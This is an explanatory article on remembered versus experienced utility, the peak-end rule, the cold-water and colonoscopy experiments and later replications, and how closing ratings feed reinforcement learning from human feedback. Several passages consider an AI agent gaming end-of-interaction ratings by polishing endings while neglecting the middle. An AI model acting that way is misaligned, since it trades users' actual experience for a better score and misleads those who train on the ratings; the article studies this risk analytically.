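# Remembered and experienced utility, and the gaming of end-of-interaction ratings

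## Two ways to measure how good an experience was

Experienced utility and remembered utility are two measures of how good or bad an experience was. Experienced utility is the sum of how the person felt from moment to moment. Remembered utility is the person's overall judgment once the experience is over. Psychologists have studied the gap between them since the early 1990s, mostly with short, unpleasant episodes. The two differ in a consistent way, because remembered utility depends heavily on the most intense moment and the last one, and very little on how long the episode lasted.

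This matters when a reward depends on someone's overall judgment of an experience. An end-of-interaction rating is a single score for the whole interaction, given at the end, such as a customer's score for a support call or a user's thumbs-up as a chatbot conversation closes. A person whose pay depends on such a score, or a program trained on it, could get better ratings by working on the ending and neglecting the rest. Whether they do is a separate question, and the answer may be different for people and programs.

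### Moments, totals and verdicts

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997), which tried to revive an old sense of the word "utility". For the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, utility meant pleasure and pain. Economists later used the word for the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, which they infer from the choices themselves. The two kinds of utility can differ. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. An economist watching his choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good for him, even though one of them causes him pain.

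*Instant utility* is how good or bad a moment feels, as the person reports it or an instrument records it at that moment. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, measured this by giving people a sliding knob to move while they watched film clips. The knob controlled a row of fifteen lights, green for pleasant feelings and red for unpleasant ones, with a yellow light in the middle for neutral. A computer logged the knob's position every second. Plotting such a record against time gives the *utility profile*, the curve of instant utility over an episode.

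*Experienced utility* is the area under that curve. If u(t) is instant utility at time t and the episode runs from 0 to T, then

$$\text{experienced utility} = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

Stretches below the neutral line count as negative. The economist Francis Edgeworth had the same idea in 1881, when he imagined a machine that would continuously trace a person's pleasure on a moving surface, so that the area under the trace was the quantity of happiness between two dates. With ratings at regular intervals, the integral becomes a sum. This measure rests on axioms about how moments combine, which imply that a minute of a given feeling counts the same wherever in the episode it falls.

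*Remembered utility* is the person's overall verdict on the episode after it has ended. In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis describe a music lover who listens raptly to a long symphony on a disc with a scratch near the end that makes a shocking noise. They argue that the noise ruins only the memory, because the half hour of pleasure has already happened, although people say that such an ending "ruined the whole experience". Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, adds that the listener will go on reliving the disappointment, and that those later moments have an instant utility of their own. How much harm a bad ending does therefore depends partly on when the episode is taken to end.

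Writers do not agree on the terms. In the 1997 paper, "experienced utility" is the broad label for utility in Bentham's sense. It covers both feelings reported in the moment and later verdicts, so remembered utility is one form of it, and the integral is called "total utility". Later usage contrasts the two. Kahneman and Riis build experienced utility out of single moments and assign remembered utility to a "remembering self" that keeps score. Pomona College's *Experienced Utility* (2023), a page of course notes, treats them as rival measures, with remembered utility used to predict what people will do next and experienced utility used to find out how someone's day went. The later usage makes it easier to compare a rating with the experience it rates. From here on, experienced utility means the total of instant utility over an episode, and remembered utility means the verdict afterwards.

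### The peak-end rule

The best-known account of how people arrive at the verdict is the *peak-end rule*:

remembered utility ≈ (peak + end) / 2

Here "peak" is instant utility at the most intense moment, which in an unpleasant episode is the worst one, and "end" is instant utility at or near the close. The formula does not include duration. Fredrickson and Kahneman coined the term *duration neglect* for the corresponding finding that an episode's length has little or no independent effect on how people judge it afterward. Length can still affect that judgment through the peak and the end, since a long ordeal may hurt more by its close than a short one would.

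They tested this directly with plotless film clips (penguins diving off a glacier, an amputation), each of which came in a short version and one about three times as long. Viewers' overall ratings correlated with the peak-end average of their running reports at 0.77 for the pleasant clips and 0.69 for the unpleasant ones. With that average held constant, the correlation between rating and duration was 0.06 for the pleasant clips and −0.02 for the unpleasant ones. This is good evidence that length matters little, but weaker evidence about endings, because the researchers had picked clips in which the feeling barely changed from start to finish.

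The effect of the ending is clearer in an experiment that Varey and Kahneman published in 1992. Participants read about another person going through something unpleasant, such as standing in an uncomfortable position or listening to a loud drill. Every five minutes, this person had supposedly rated the discomfort from 0 to 10. The episodes lasted 15 to 35 minutes, and the discomfort stopped as soon as they ended. Participants then judged how bad each episode had been overall. Two of the series of ratings were 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4.

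| Discomfort ratings | Length | Sum | Plain average | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 minutes | 15 | 5 | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 20 minutes | 19 | 4.75 | (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 |

Participants judged the longer series to be milder, even though it is the shorter series plus five more minutes of discomfort. Its total is therefore worse on any scale where a rating of 4 is at all unpleasant.

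That judgement breaks *temporal monotonicity*, the principle that adding unpleasant moments to an episode makes it worse and adding pleasant ones makes it better. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, regard this as the most compelling rule for evaluating episodes, with the appeal of a principle of logic. Summing the moments over time always satisfies the rule, but averaging them can break it, because adding a moment that is bad but less bad than the others improves the average.

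As the table shows, a plain average of all the ratings also puts the longer series slightly ahead, so this pair of series alone can't distinguish the peak-end rule from averaging. The evidence for the peak-end rule comes from the full set of episodes. Fredrickson and Kahneman report that, in a later reanalysis of the data, an unweighted combination of peak and end explained 94% of the variance in the judgements. Adding duration explained a further 3%, a statistically significant but very small effect.

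A fit of 94% is remarkably high for psychology, and some of it must come from the set-up, because the participants knew nothing about the episode except a handful of numbers. They had felt none of the discomfort themselves, so misremembered pain can't explain their judgments. They combined the ratings in a way that ignored how long the episode lasted. Experiments with cold water and with colonoscopies found that people judge their own pain in much the same way.

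People mostly avoid this mistake when they can compare the two experiences directly. Kahneman and colleagues mention in their 1997 paper that people who choose between a short hypothetical profile and the same profile with extra discomfort almost always pick the short one. The same kind of error appears when people judge profiles one by one, as they do when they rate a single conversation as it closes.

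### How a rating becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make highly rewarded actions more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores the helpfulness of an answer or the pleasantness of a conversation, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets the number from people instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they use the reward model to score new outputs from the language model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores.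 Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". Because the reward model's predictions replace human judgments in this last step, a regular quirk in how people judge can pass into the training.

Most reward models for behaviour that unfolds over time contain an assumption about how people judge it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. Their reward model gives each step t of a clip a number r, and it predicts the choice between clips A and B from the two sums:

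$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp \sum_t r(A_t)}{\exp \sum_t r(A_t) + \exp \sum_t r(B_t)}$$

This formula uses the same arithmetic as experienced utility, but as a theory of the rater. Christiano and colleagues note that it could be read as describing a human who is indifferent to when things happen within a clip. That assumption mattered little for their clips, which lasted one to two seconds, but it matters a good deal over a half-hour conversation. The people who preferred 2-5-8-4 to 2-5-8 were not indifferent to timing. Machine learning research has also raised doubts about the sum. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that differences in regret, roughly how far behaviour fell short of the best available, predict human preferences between clips better than differences in summed reward.

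Feedback can also be a rating of a single episode rather than a comparison, which is closer to the star rating at the end of a call. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) train on such ratings in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. With either kind of feedback, many different sets of step-by-step rewards fit the same verdicts on whole episodes, as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for comparisons, so the algorithm needs some assumption to choose among them. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, spread an episode's estimated worth evenly over its time steps, reasoning that nobody can know in advance which steps were responsible.

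Engineers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as interactions get longer. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) calls a reward given at the end "temporally flat" because useful questions, errors and later repairs all receive the same credit. The reward in that system depends on whether the final state of a database is correct, which is a crude but accurate measure of the outcome.

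A human score given at the end has the same flatness and a further defect. Before any algorithm distributes the score, the rater has already reduced half an hour to one number, using weights that depend on memory. If those weights are close to the peak-end rule, a dull or unhelpful middle barely lowers the agent's score. Training on the score alone cannot correct for this, because the score does not record how the middle felt.

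The obvious remedy is to have people rate each step of an interaction as it happens, which produces a utility profile. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a version called reward sketching, in which a person watches a recording and draws a curve with the mouse to show how well things are going at each point. This resembles Fredrickson and Kahneman's sliding knob, except that the curve tracks the quality of the behaviour rather than the viewer's feelings. It also takes the rater much more effort than one tap at the end.

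### Four questions for every case

Nothing so far proves that anyone games a closing score. That takes several conditions at once, and they can fail separately.

1. **Did the ending move the rating?** The peak-end rule predicts that it should. But the 94% comes from short lists of numbers, and a real customer may care mainly about whether the problem got solved.
2. **Could the agent change the ending cheaply?** A warm goodbye costs a chatbot one sentence. If the only way to a good ending is to do the whole job well, there is nothing to game.
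3. **Did the agent do so because of the rating?** People end things kindly out of manners, and a language model may do so because it imitates text in which people do. The telling evidence is behaviour that changes when somebody introduces the rating, removes it or moves it to a different point.
4. **Was the person worse off?** A pleasant ending is a good thing in itself, and if it costs nothing elsewhere it raises experienced utility along with the score. Harm requires something more: effort drained from the middle, extra discomfort as in 2-5-8-4, or a cost that falls outside the episode, such as money spent or a decision the person comes to regret.

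## Cold water and colonoscopies: adding a milder ending

The people who judged 2-5-8-4 to be milder than 2-5-8 were reading about someone else's discomfort. In the early 1990s Daniel Kahneman and several collaborators tested the same idea on people judging their own experience. Students watched films or held a hand in cold water. Hospital patients had a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube.

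### Short films and long ones

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students at Berkeley sixteen film clips, twelve of which came in two lengths. The short versions ran 21 to 41 seconds and the long ones 64 to 125 seconds. Each student saw only one version of each clip, moved the sliding knob while it played, and then marked a 100-millimetre line to rate their overall pleasure or displeasure. These ratings closely followed the peak-end average, and once that average was taken into account, they had almost no relation to length.

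Students did judge the long unpleasant clips more harshly than the short ones, by about ten points on the line. The knob records show that displeasure grew as the clips ran on, so the long versions had worse peaks and ends, which explains the gap. A separate group of viewers mostly answered that the pictures themselves had not become nastier.

Two of the pleasant clips violated temporal monotonicity. Students who saw 100 seconds of a puppy playing with a flower rated it slightly lower than students who saw 33 seconds, and the same happened with waves breaking on a beach. Yet average feeling stayed positive throughout the waves clip and until almost the end of the puppy clip. The differences were only three and six points, each between two groups of sixteen people, so they are suggestive at best.

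The unpleasant clips are a poor test of endings because the worst moment and the last moment were nearly the same (they correlated at 0.91). The worst moment alone predicted the verdict better than the average of the two. Fredrickson had found stronger evidence in her doctoral research, which the film paper summarises. Participants talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Some believed the relationship would end that day, and others expected to continue on another day. Among those who thought it was over, the verdict on the whole relationship closely matched how they had felt during the last conversation. Among the others, it did not match at all. The last conversation was equally recent for everyone, so the difference came from people's belief that they had reached the end rather than from recency.

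In a second film experiment, 96 students ranked the clips without using the knob. The researchers asked them to help choose clips that would displease a future audience as little as possible. Length again had little effect on the rankings. In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000) disagree about how to interpret this. Ariely and Loewenstein think the students may have expected the researchers to set the length of each clip, in which case ranking the clips by their average unpleasantness was sensible. Kahneman calls that reading strained, because the instructions referred to the clips the students had just seen, and no student knew that other versions existed. His reading fits the instructions better, but a ranking made for strangers is weak evidence of what people would choose for themselves.

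### Ninety seconds of cold water

In a cold-water experiment published in 1993, Kahneman and colleagues gave people that choice directly. They recruited 32 male students and told them to expect three trials with a hand in cold water, supposedly to compare discomfort on the left and right sides of the body. In the short trial, the participant kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while a hidden pump gradually warmed the water to about 15°C, which is still painful but less so for most people. The order of the trials varied, and the participant spent seven minutes on a personality questionnaire after each one. The experimenter then asked him which trial he would like to repeat. After choosing, he learned that there would be no third trial.

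Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one. If they had all been trying to minimise their pain, nobody would have.

The participants also reported their discomfort throughout each trial, on a meter running from 0 to 14. The average reading at 60 seconds was almost the same in both trials (8.44 and 8.34), so the first minute of the long trial was no easier. As the water then warmed, discomfort fell by two points or more for 21 participants, from an average of 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at 90 seconds. The other eleven felt little or no relief, and two of them reported that the pain got worse.

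The peak-end rule makes a different prediction for each group. If the 60-second reading was close to the peak, the 21 who felt relief have a peak-end average of roughly 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4) / 2, or about 6.5, for the long one. They should prefer the long trial, and 17 of the 21 did. For the other 11, the two averages are about equal, so they should have no clear preference. Five chose the long trial and six chose the short one.

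As with 2-5-8-4, a plain average of every moment would predict much the same result. Ariely and Loewenstein make the related point that choices like these do not by themselves demonstrate duration neglect, and Kahneman accepts this in their joint comment. The choices do show that a better ending can lead people to choose more pain.

### Other reasons to choose the longer trial

When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without live ratings, 24 of 37 new participants chose the long trial, almost the same proportion as before. They dropped the ratings because reporting pain continuously on the meter might have fixed the worst and last moments in people's minds and so affected their choice.

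Another possibility is that people forgot which trial had lasted longer. When asked after choosing, only 17 of the 32 original participants got it right, while nine saw no difference and six thought the long trial had been the shorter one. But beliefs about length had little to do with the choice. The choice had a correlation of 0.16 with those beliefs and 0.80 with remembered overall discomfort. One participant muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense," when he came to compare the lengths.

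On average, the participants also misremembered the long trial as causing less discomfort overall and being easier to cope with, although it contained everything in the short trial plus another thirty seconds.

In their 1997 paper Kahneman and colleagues consider whether the participants had some good reason to want the longer trial:

- **They wanted to endure more.** The interviews gave no sign of this, and all of them took their hand out of the water as soon as they were allowed to.
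- **They enjoyed the warming.** None of them described the last thirty seconds as pleasurable.
- **It felt better afterwards.** Relief was in fact more intense after the short trial, which should have pushed people towards choosing it.

The last answer is the strongest because it reverses the rival explanation. The first two depend partly on what people told an interviewer, and people don't always explain their own choices well.

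Participants might also have chosen rationally, accepting thirty extra seconds of discomfort in exchange for a nicer memory. The 1993 paper rejects this explanation, arguing that they picked the memory they disliked less and trusted it as a guide to the experience. The researchers call the choice "a mistake" and doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water. They did not run the towel test, though it would have been easy to do and would have shown whether people want the extra thirty seconds when they decide at that moment.

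Schreiber and Kahneman got a similar result with unpleasant noise. Listeners heard two sounds, one immediately after the other, and said which they would rather hear again. In one pair, the first sound lasted ten seconds at 78 decibels, and the second was the same sound followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. Listeners tended to choose the longer sound in such pairs. Kahneman and colleagues report that the pattern held steady over ten decisions, five of which compared a long sound with a short one. The effect therefore does not depend on cold water or on a long gap before the choice, and a little practice did not eliminate it.

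### Pain reported every minute

In their first colonoscopy study, published in 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman observed the procedure without changing it. Patients at a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every 60 seconds until the doctor removed the instrument. Afterwards they rated the "total amount of pain experienced" and ranked the colonoscopy against other unpleasant events, such as stubbing a toe or an average visit to the dentist. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average and ranged from four minutes to more than an hour.

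The overall rating had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average and 0.03 with the length of the procedure. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this with the pain records of two patients. Most people who see the two curves think Patient B had the worse time, but the peak-end rule correctly predicts that Patient A will remember the procedure as worse, because A was in much more pain at the end.

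The doctors' ratings of each patient's overall discomfort also followed the peak and the end but not the length. When the researchers asked the doctors whether they should have given more anaesthetic, their answers were almost uncorrelated with how long the procedure had lasted (0.05).

Ariely and Loewenstein object that most of these patients had taken drugs. Only 17% had none, and some received a sedative that disturbs the sense of time, which may explain why the length of the procedure had little effect on their ratings. Kahneman replies that the patients were hardly oblivious, since their worst moments averaged 7.7 out of 10 and someone had asked them about their pain every minute. The small group who took no drugs showed no effect of length either. The doctors had taken no sedative that could distort their own sense of time, although Ariely and Loewenstein suggest that they may have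 allowed for the drugs' effect on their patients' memories. Patients may not have ignored length completely, but nothing in this exchange suggests that it mattered a great deal.

About a month later, 89 of the patients said whether they would prefer a colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray in future, and Ariely and colleagues report that the answers were unrelated to how long their own procedure had lasted. Ariely and Loewenstein doubt that this was an error. Four experts told them that the length of one colonoscopy seems to be a poor predictor of the length of the same patient's next one. If so, a patient planning ahead has no reason to take it into account. Ariely and Loewenstein are right about that decision, but when someone uses the verdict to assess a past episode, its actual length counts, whether or not the next one will be similar.

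### Leaving the instrument in place

The 1996 study could only compare patients whose procedures happened to end differently, so it could not show whether a better ending causes a better verdict. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) reported a randomized trial that changed the ending, with 682 patients recruited in 1994 and 1995. The laboratory experiments had changed endings to learn how memory works. This trial was the first of these studies to do so to improve the verdict, in the hope that patients with a milder memory would be more willing to come back.

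At the start of each procedure, the staff assigned the patient a sealed envelope. They opened it only once the instrument was fully inserted, so its contents could not affect how they handled the earlier stages. For half the patients, the instructions were to let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The staff stayed in position and behaved as usual to keep patients from noticing a difference. On average, the extended procedures took a little under a minute longer than the standard ones.

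| | Standard ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Length (minutes) | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Pain in the first three minutes (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Remembered total discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

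The milder ending reduced remembered discomfort by half a point, or about 10%, and chance is an unlikely explanation (P = 0.006). The reduction is close to what the peak-end rule predicts: averaging the worst pain with the pain in the last three minutes gives 5.3 for the standard group and 4.85 for the extended group, a difference of 0.45. Some of the half-point reduction may still be due to chance, because the extended group also reported slightly less pain in the first three minutes, before anyone had opened the envelopes that assigned patients to groups.

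The peak-end rule looks weaker across individual patients. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain over the procedure (0.56) than with pain at the worst moment (0.44) or in the last three minutes (0.33). Its correlation with the procedure's length was again weak (0.10). Patients' memories therefore reflected the middle of the procedure as well as its peak and end, and later research has questioned how much weight the end deserves.

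The result on return visits is much weaker, although this was the trial's main outcome. Over a median follow-up of 5.3 years, 53% of the extended group came back, against 48% of the standard group, a gap that could easily be chance. The odds of returning were 18% higher in the extended group, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% lower to 59% higher. When Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for three strong predictors of return (an earlier colonoscopy, the reason for the examination and any abnormal findings), the increase in odds became 41%, with an interval from 2% to 96%. They picked those predictors by a statistical search through the same data, which makes the adjusted figure less trustworthy than one from an analysis planned in advance.

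The gain came almost entirely from the 426 patients who had at most one of the three predictors. In that group, 43% returned after the extended ending and 32% after the standard one, which amounts to one additional return for every nine patients treated. Patients with two or three predictors returned at nearly the same rate after either ending, presumably because they had a medical reason to.

Changing the ending also required no drug or new equipment, and took at most three minutes. The trial doesn't show whether doctors who stood to gain from good ratings would start prolonging procedures on their own initiative, because the envelope determined which ending each patient received.

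### Were the patients better or worse off?

Patients arguably gained from the milder ending. Redelmeier and colleagues cite 1980s figures that gave a 50-year-old a 5% risk of colorectal cancer by age 80 and a 2.5% risk of dying from it. Colonoscopy can reduce that risk only if people are willing to have it, and some patients avoid medical care because of what they remember. For example, about a fifth of women who refuse mammography give the pain of earlier examinations as their only reason. A milder memory is also a benefit in itself, since unpleasant memories are unpleasant to have.

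In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, Armitage (2025) also argues on grounds of fairness that finding disease early usually costs less than treating it late, which frees resources for other patients, and that the groups who now come forward least would benefit most. However, he treats it as established that the longer procedure raised return rates, which the trial supports only after adjustment. The trial also counted visits rather than cancers found, and not every patient needed a second colonoscopy.

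These possible benefits came with a small amount of additional discomfort. Multiplying average pain by average length gives about 99 for the standard group and 97 for the extended group, so the group figures show no increase in total pain. But that comparison mixes in ordinary differences between patients. For any one patient, the alternative to the extra interval was having the instrument out, which Kahneman and colleagues concede in the 1997 paper would certainly have been preferable. Even on the favourable figure of one more return per nine patients, the other eight went through the extra interval and got only a milder memory.

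The more serious complaint is about consent. Patients agreed in writing to take part in the study, but nobody told them, then or later, whether the staff had prolonged their procedure. A trial has a scientific reason for this secrecy, but a hospital that adopted the method as routine care would not. Armitage argues that patients would probably consider extra discomfort with no immediate medical benefit significant, so a doctor who doesn't tell them about it fails to respect their autonomy. He also denies that the practice is a harmless nudge, because a nudge leaves people free to refuse, and patients can't refuse something they don't know about.

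If a doctor explains that the next two minutes serve only to improve the patient's memory of the procedure, the memory may not improve. Armitage notes that the trial did not test this and calls for research on it. Until someone does that research, hospitals have no evidence that they must choose between being honest with patients and giving them a milder memory.

He also considers the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an act with a foreseen bad result, provided that the person intends only the good result and has no harmless way to achieve it. He thinks the defence fails, partly because the doctor intends the prolonged pain as a means to the better memory. This is disputable, because the mildness of the last minutes is what improves the memory, and the doctor would presumably prefer that they didn't hurt at all. He also objects that the extra discomfort is unnecessary because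 there are other ways to get patients to return, which is harder to answer.

In their 1993 cold-water paper, a decade before the trial's results appeared, Kahneman and colleagues observed that few patients would agree beforehand to more pain for the sake of a better memory. But patients who had been through both versions would generally choose to repeat the longer one, and people usually think a choice based on experience is better informed than one based on a description. The researchers left open which preference a doctor should follow. The experienced patient's choice, however, relies on the memory that the doctor has altered. If a milder ending makes people misjudge how much an episode hurt, their later approval is poor evidence that the doctor was right to prolong it.

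Much of the problem disappears if the doctor improves the ending without making the procedure longer. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that physicians might take special care to be gentle in the final moments when a patient is awake. Withdrawing the instrument more gently, without taking more time, reduces both the pain the patient feels and the pain they remember, and does not require the doctor to hide anything from the patient.

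## How strong is the effect of endings, and when does it fail?

The colonoscopy trial supported the peak-end rule more strongly in comparisons between groups than in comparisons between individual patients. Psychologists have since tested the rule on word lists, recitals, boxes of household junk and weeks of ordinary life. The ending mattered a good deal in some of these tests and hardly at all in others.

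### Pooling the results

In the meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes from many studies, each measuring how closely a feature of an experience was related to people's later verdict on it. For the peak and end, the correlation was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). Peak and end therefore account for about a third of the variation in verdicts, which is the square of the correlation. This is a large effect for psychology, though smaller than the correlations of 0.67 to 0.77 in the early film and colonoscopy studies. It held up across the conditions the researchers examined.

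They then compared the peak and end with other features of an experience. The first moment, the least intense moment, the trend (whether things got better or worse) and the amount of variation all predicted the verdict less well. Duration had essentially no effect, as Fredrickson and Kahneman had claimed. But the plain average of the whole experience predicted the verdict about as well as the peak and end did.

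That last result is awkward for the peak-end rule, because in most natural episodes the three quantities move together. A bad day at work usually has a bad average, a bad worst hour and a bad last hour. Suppose people judge an experience purely by its average, plus some random error, so that average and verdict correlate at 0.60. Suppose also that the average correlates at 0.95 with the peak-end score. The peak-end score will then correlate with the verdict at

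$$0.60 \times 0.95 = 0.57$$

although nobody has given the peak or the end any special weight. The same arithmetic works in reverse. If people used only the peak and the end, the average would look almost as good.

A correlation of 0.58 can't show that the ending causes the rating, and anyone who wants to game a rating needs to know how much the ending affects it. The last of twenty equally long moments contributes a twentieth of the rating if people average all the moments, but half if they follow the peak-end rule.

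Experiments that change the ending avoid this problem, but they tend to change other things too. The warmer water, for example, also lowered the average discomfort and made the trial end on an improving trend. Researchers who re-examined the end effect in 2016 reproduced the usual findings but presented evidence that other processes caused them. They concluded that a moment does not get extra weight simply because it comes last.

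Fredrickson's study of new acquaintances fits this conclusion, since the last conversation predicted people's overall judgment only if they thought it was the last. An agent that only wants a good score can use better endings without knowing why they work, but the reason determines when they will stop working.

### Holding the average constant

One way to isolate the effect of the ending is to predict people's overall rating of an experience from the average, peak and final ratings they gave during it, taken together. The estimate for each then reflects only what the other two can't explain.

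Interviewers for the National Study of Daily Experiences phoned American adults on seven consecutive evenings and asked how much of the time they had felt cheerful, calm, lonely, irritable and so on. On the last evening they also asked about the week as a whole. A smaller study asked similar questions of a group of mostly students over five working days. The table gives the weight of each predictor in people's ratings of the whole week. A weight of 0.20 means that when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same, the rating rises by 0.20 standard deviations.

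| | Average of all days | Last day | Most intense day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good feelings, 1,812 US adults | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Bad feelings, 1,812 US adults | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Good feelings, 162 mostly students | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Bad feelings, 162 mostly students | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

The average has by far the largest weight in every row. The last day also added something to the overall judgment of good feelings, and the worst day added something to the judgment of bad ones, so each kind of feeling followed a different half of the peak-end rule. These differences between good and bad feelings could be due to chance in the student group, but they are clear in the larger survey.

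A likely explanation is that people remember bad experiences better than good ones. The worst day of the week is easy to recall, but good days are hard to tell apart, so someone judging how cheerful the week was may rely on how cheerful they feel now.

In the survey's raw coefficients, the last day counted about three times as much as any other day for good feelings. It made up just under a third of the total weight, compared with a seventh if all days had counted equally. For bad feelings it counted no more than any other day. The figure for good feelings may be too high, because people described their last day and their week in the same phone call, and a good mood that evening could have improved both answers.

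Most weeks and most conversations mix good and bad feelings, and the peak-end rule doesn't specify whether the peak of a mixed episode is its best moment or its worst. One solution is to subtract bad feelings from good ones and include both the best day and the worst day as predictors. With this method, the last day had a weight of 0.14 in the student group and 0.16 in the survey, compared with 0.41 and 0.88 for the average. Among the students, the worst day also had a substantial weight (0.29) and the best day did not, but this pattern did not appear in the larger survey.

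In other studies of ordinary experience, endings mattered even less. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in which people from three national samples reconstructed a day and then judged it. The best predictor of their judgment was their average feeling, weighted by how long each part of the day lasted, and they largely ignored how the day ended. The paper also notes that the famous demonstrations of the effect involve very intense episodes, such as cold water, endoscopy and childbirth, and that the evidence from milder episodes is weaker.

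Endings partly explain how people remember tiring mental work. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that the average, the peak and the end each contributed to people's later ratings of how hard and unpleasant a demanding task had been.

Dividing an experience into parts also seems to matter. Listeners at a music recital based their overall verdict on the average of their ratings of the separate pieces, and even for a single piece, the peak and end contributed little to the verdict. But listeners who heard the pieces in order of rising emotional intensity remembered a more intense recital than those who heard them in falling order. A chat in which the user asks for four different things is more like a recital than a minute in cold water.

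At least one well-known extension of the rule has also failed to replicate. In the original research, people were less satisfied with a very desirable sweet followed by a less desirable one than with the more desirable one alone. Three later experiments with small gifts found little sign of this effect in children or adults.

### Moments that come to mind

Memory might explain the ending's weight if position alone doesn't. People may judge an experience by the moments they recall most easily, which include the last ones, because they are fresh, and the most intense ones, because they are distinctive. If so, a memorable beginning should count as well.

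Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues, in *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences*, tested the effect of endings with lists of six words. In their first experiment, 38 people saw 32 lists, one word at a time, and rated how pleasant each list was from 0 to 100. Most of the words were neutral, but three quarters of the lists contained one nasty word, placed first, last or in the middle. After each rating, participants typed the words that came to mind.

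A nasty word lowered people's ratings of a list more when it came first or last than when it came in the middle. The difference from the middle was 0.31 standard deviations for first place and 0.22 for last place, both fairly small. People also remembered the nasty word better in those positions. When they could recall it, they rated the list 15.7 points below their average for all-neutral lists, and when they couldn't, 8.5 points below. Ratings were lowest when the nasty word was one of the first two words they typed.

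Recall and rating might go together because words that a person finds especially upsetting are both easier to remember and more damaging to the rating. To address this, Aldrovandi and colleagues changed how memorable the nasty words were in a later experiment, and the ratings moved as the memory account predicts. The first and last positions also had more influence than the middle when 21 other people rated lists without any memory test, which suggests that people weren't relying on memory only because they expected a test.

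These episodes are very small, and a list of words evokes little feeling. A further experiment with short illustrated stories gave similar results, which partly addresses this concern. If the account is right, a warm goodbye should improve an agent's score only when the user has nothing more vivid to recall. If a chatbot lost an hour of someone's work mid-conversation, for example, they would remember that more than its goodbye.

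### When the question comes

The memory account also implies that the ending should lose its advantage as it becomes less fresh. Aldrovandi and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Montgomery and Unnava that found this. Participants read about a holiday whose incidents ranged from a bad sunburn to the discovery of a festival. For some, the incidents got better over time, and for others they got worse. People who rated the holiday immediately preferred the improving version, but people who rated it after a delay preferred the worsening one. The delay had made the later incidents harder to recall.

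The most extensive work on timing, Sinclair, Wang and Adcock's *First impressions or good endings* (2024), reached a different result. In nine studies, 569 people played a game modelled on a garage sale, opening boxes and seeing the contents one item at a time. Each box held twenty items, most nearly worthless, such as an old alarm clock, and a few worth more, such as a nice lamp (Duke Today, *Yet Another Reason Why You Should Sleep on it*, 2024). Every box had the same total value, but the valuable items came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, or were spread evenly. Participants earned real money according to the boxes they chose, so they had a reason to judge carefully.

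When the questions came soon after the boxes, people strongly preferred and overvalued the ones that started well. Each box was worth $5, but in the six same-day studies, Sinclair and colleagues found that people valued boxes with an early cluster of valuable items about $0.41 higher than boxes with a late one, a gap of 8% of the true value. The gap was statistically significant in five of the six studies. A late cluster did not detectably raise valuations compared with spreading the valuable items evenly; the $0.04 difference was well within chance.

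After a night's delay, the advantage of a good beginning disappeared. People now preferred boxes with a cluster of valuable items, wherever the cluster came, so good endings did as well as good beginnings but no better. In the final study, the preference for early rewards lasted among people who had given a judgement soon after the experience.

This last finding matters for the design of rating forms. If a company asks for a score as a conversation closes and sends a fuller survey the next morning, hoping for a more considered opinion, the first question may already have fixed the answer to the second. A company that wants the next-day judgement may have to skip the immediate rating.

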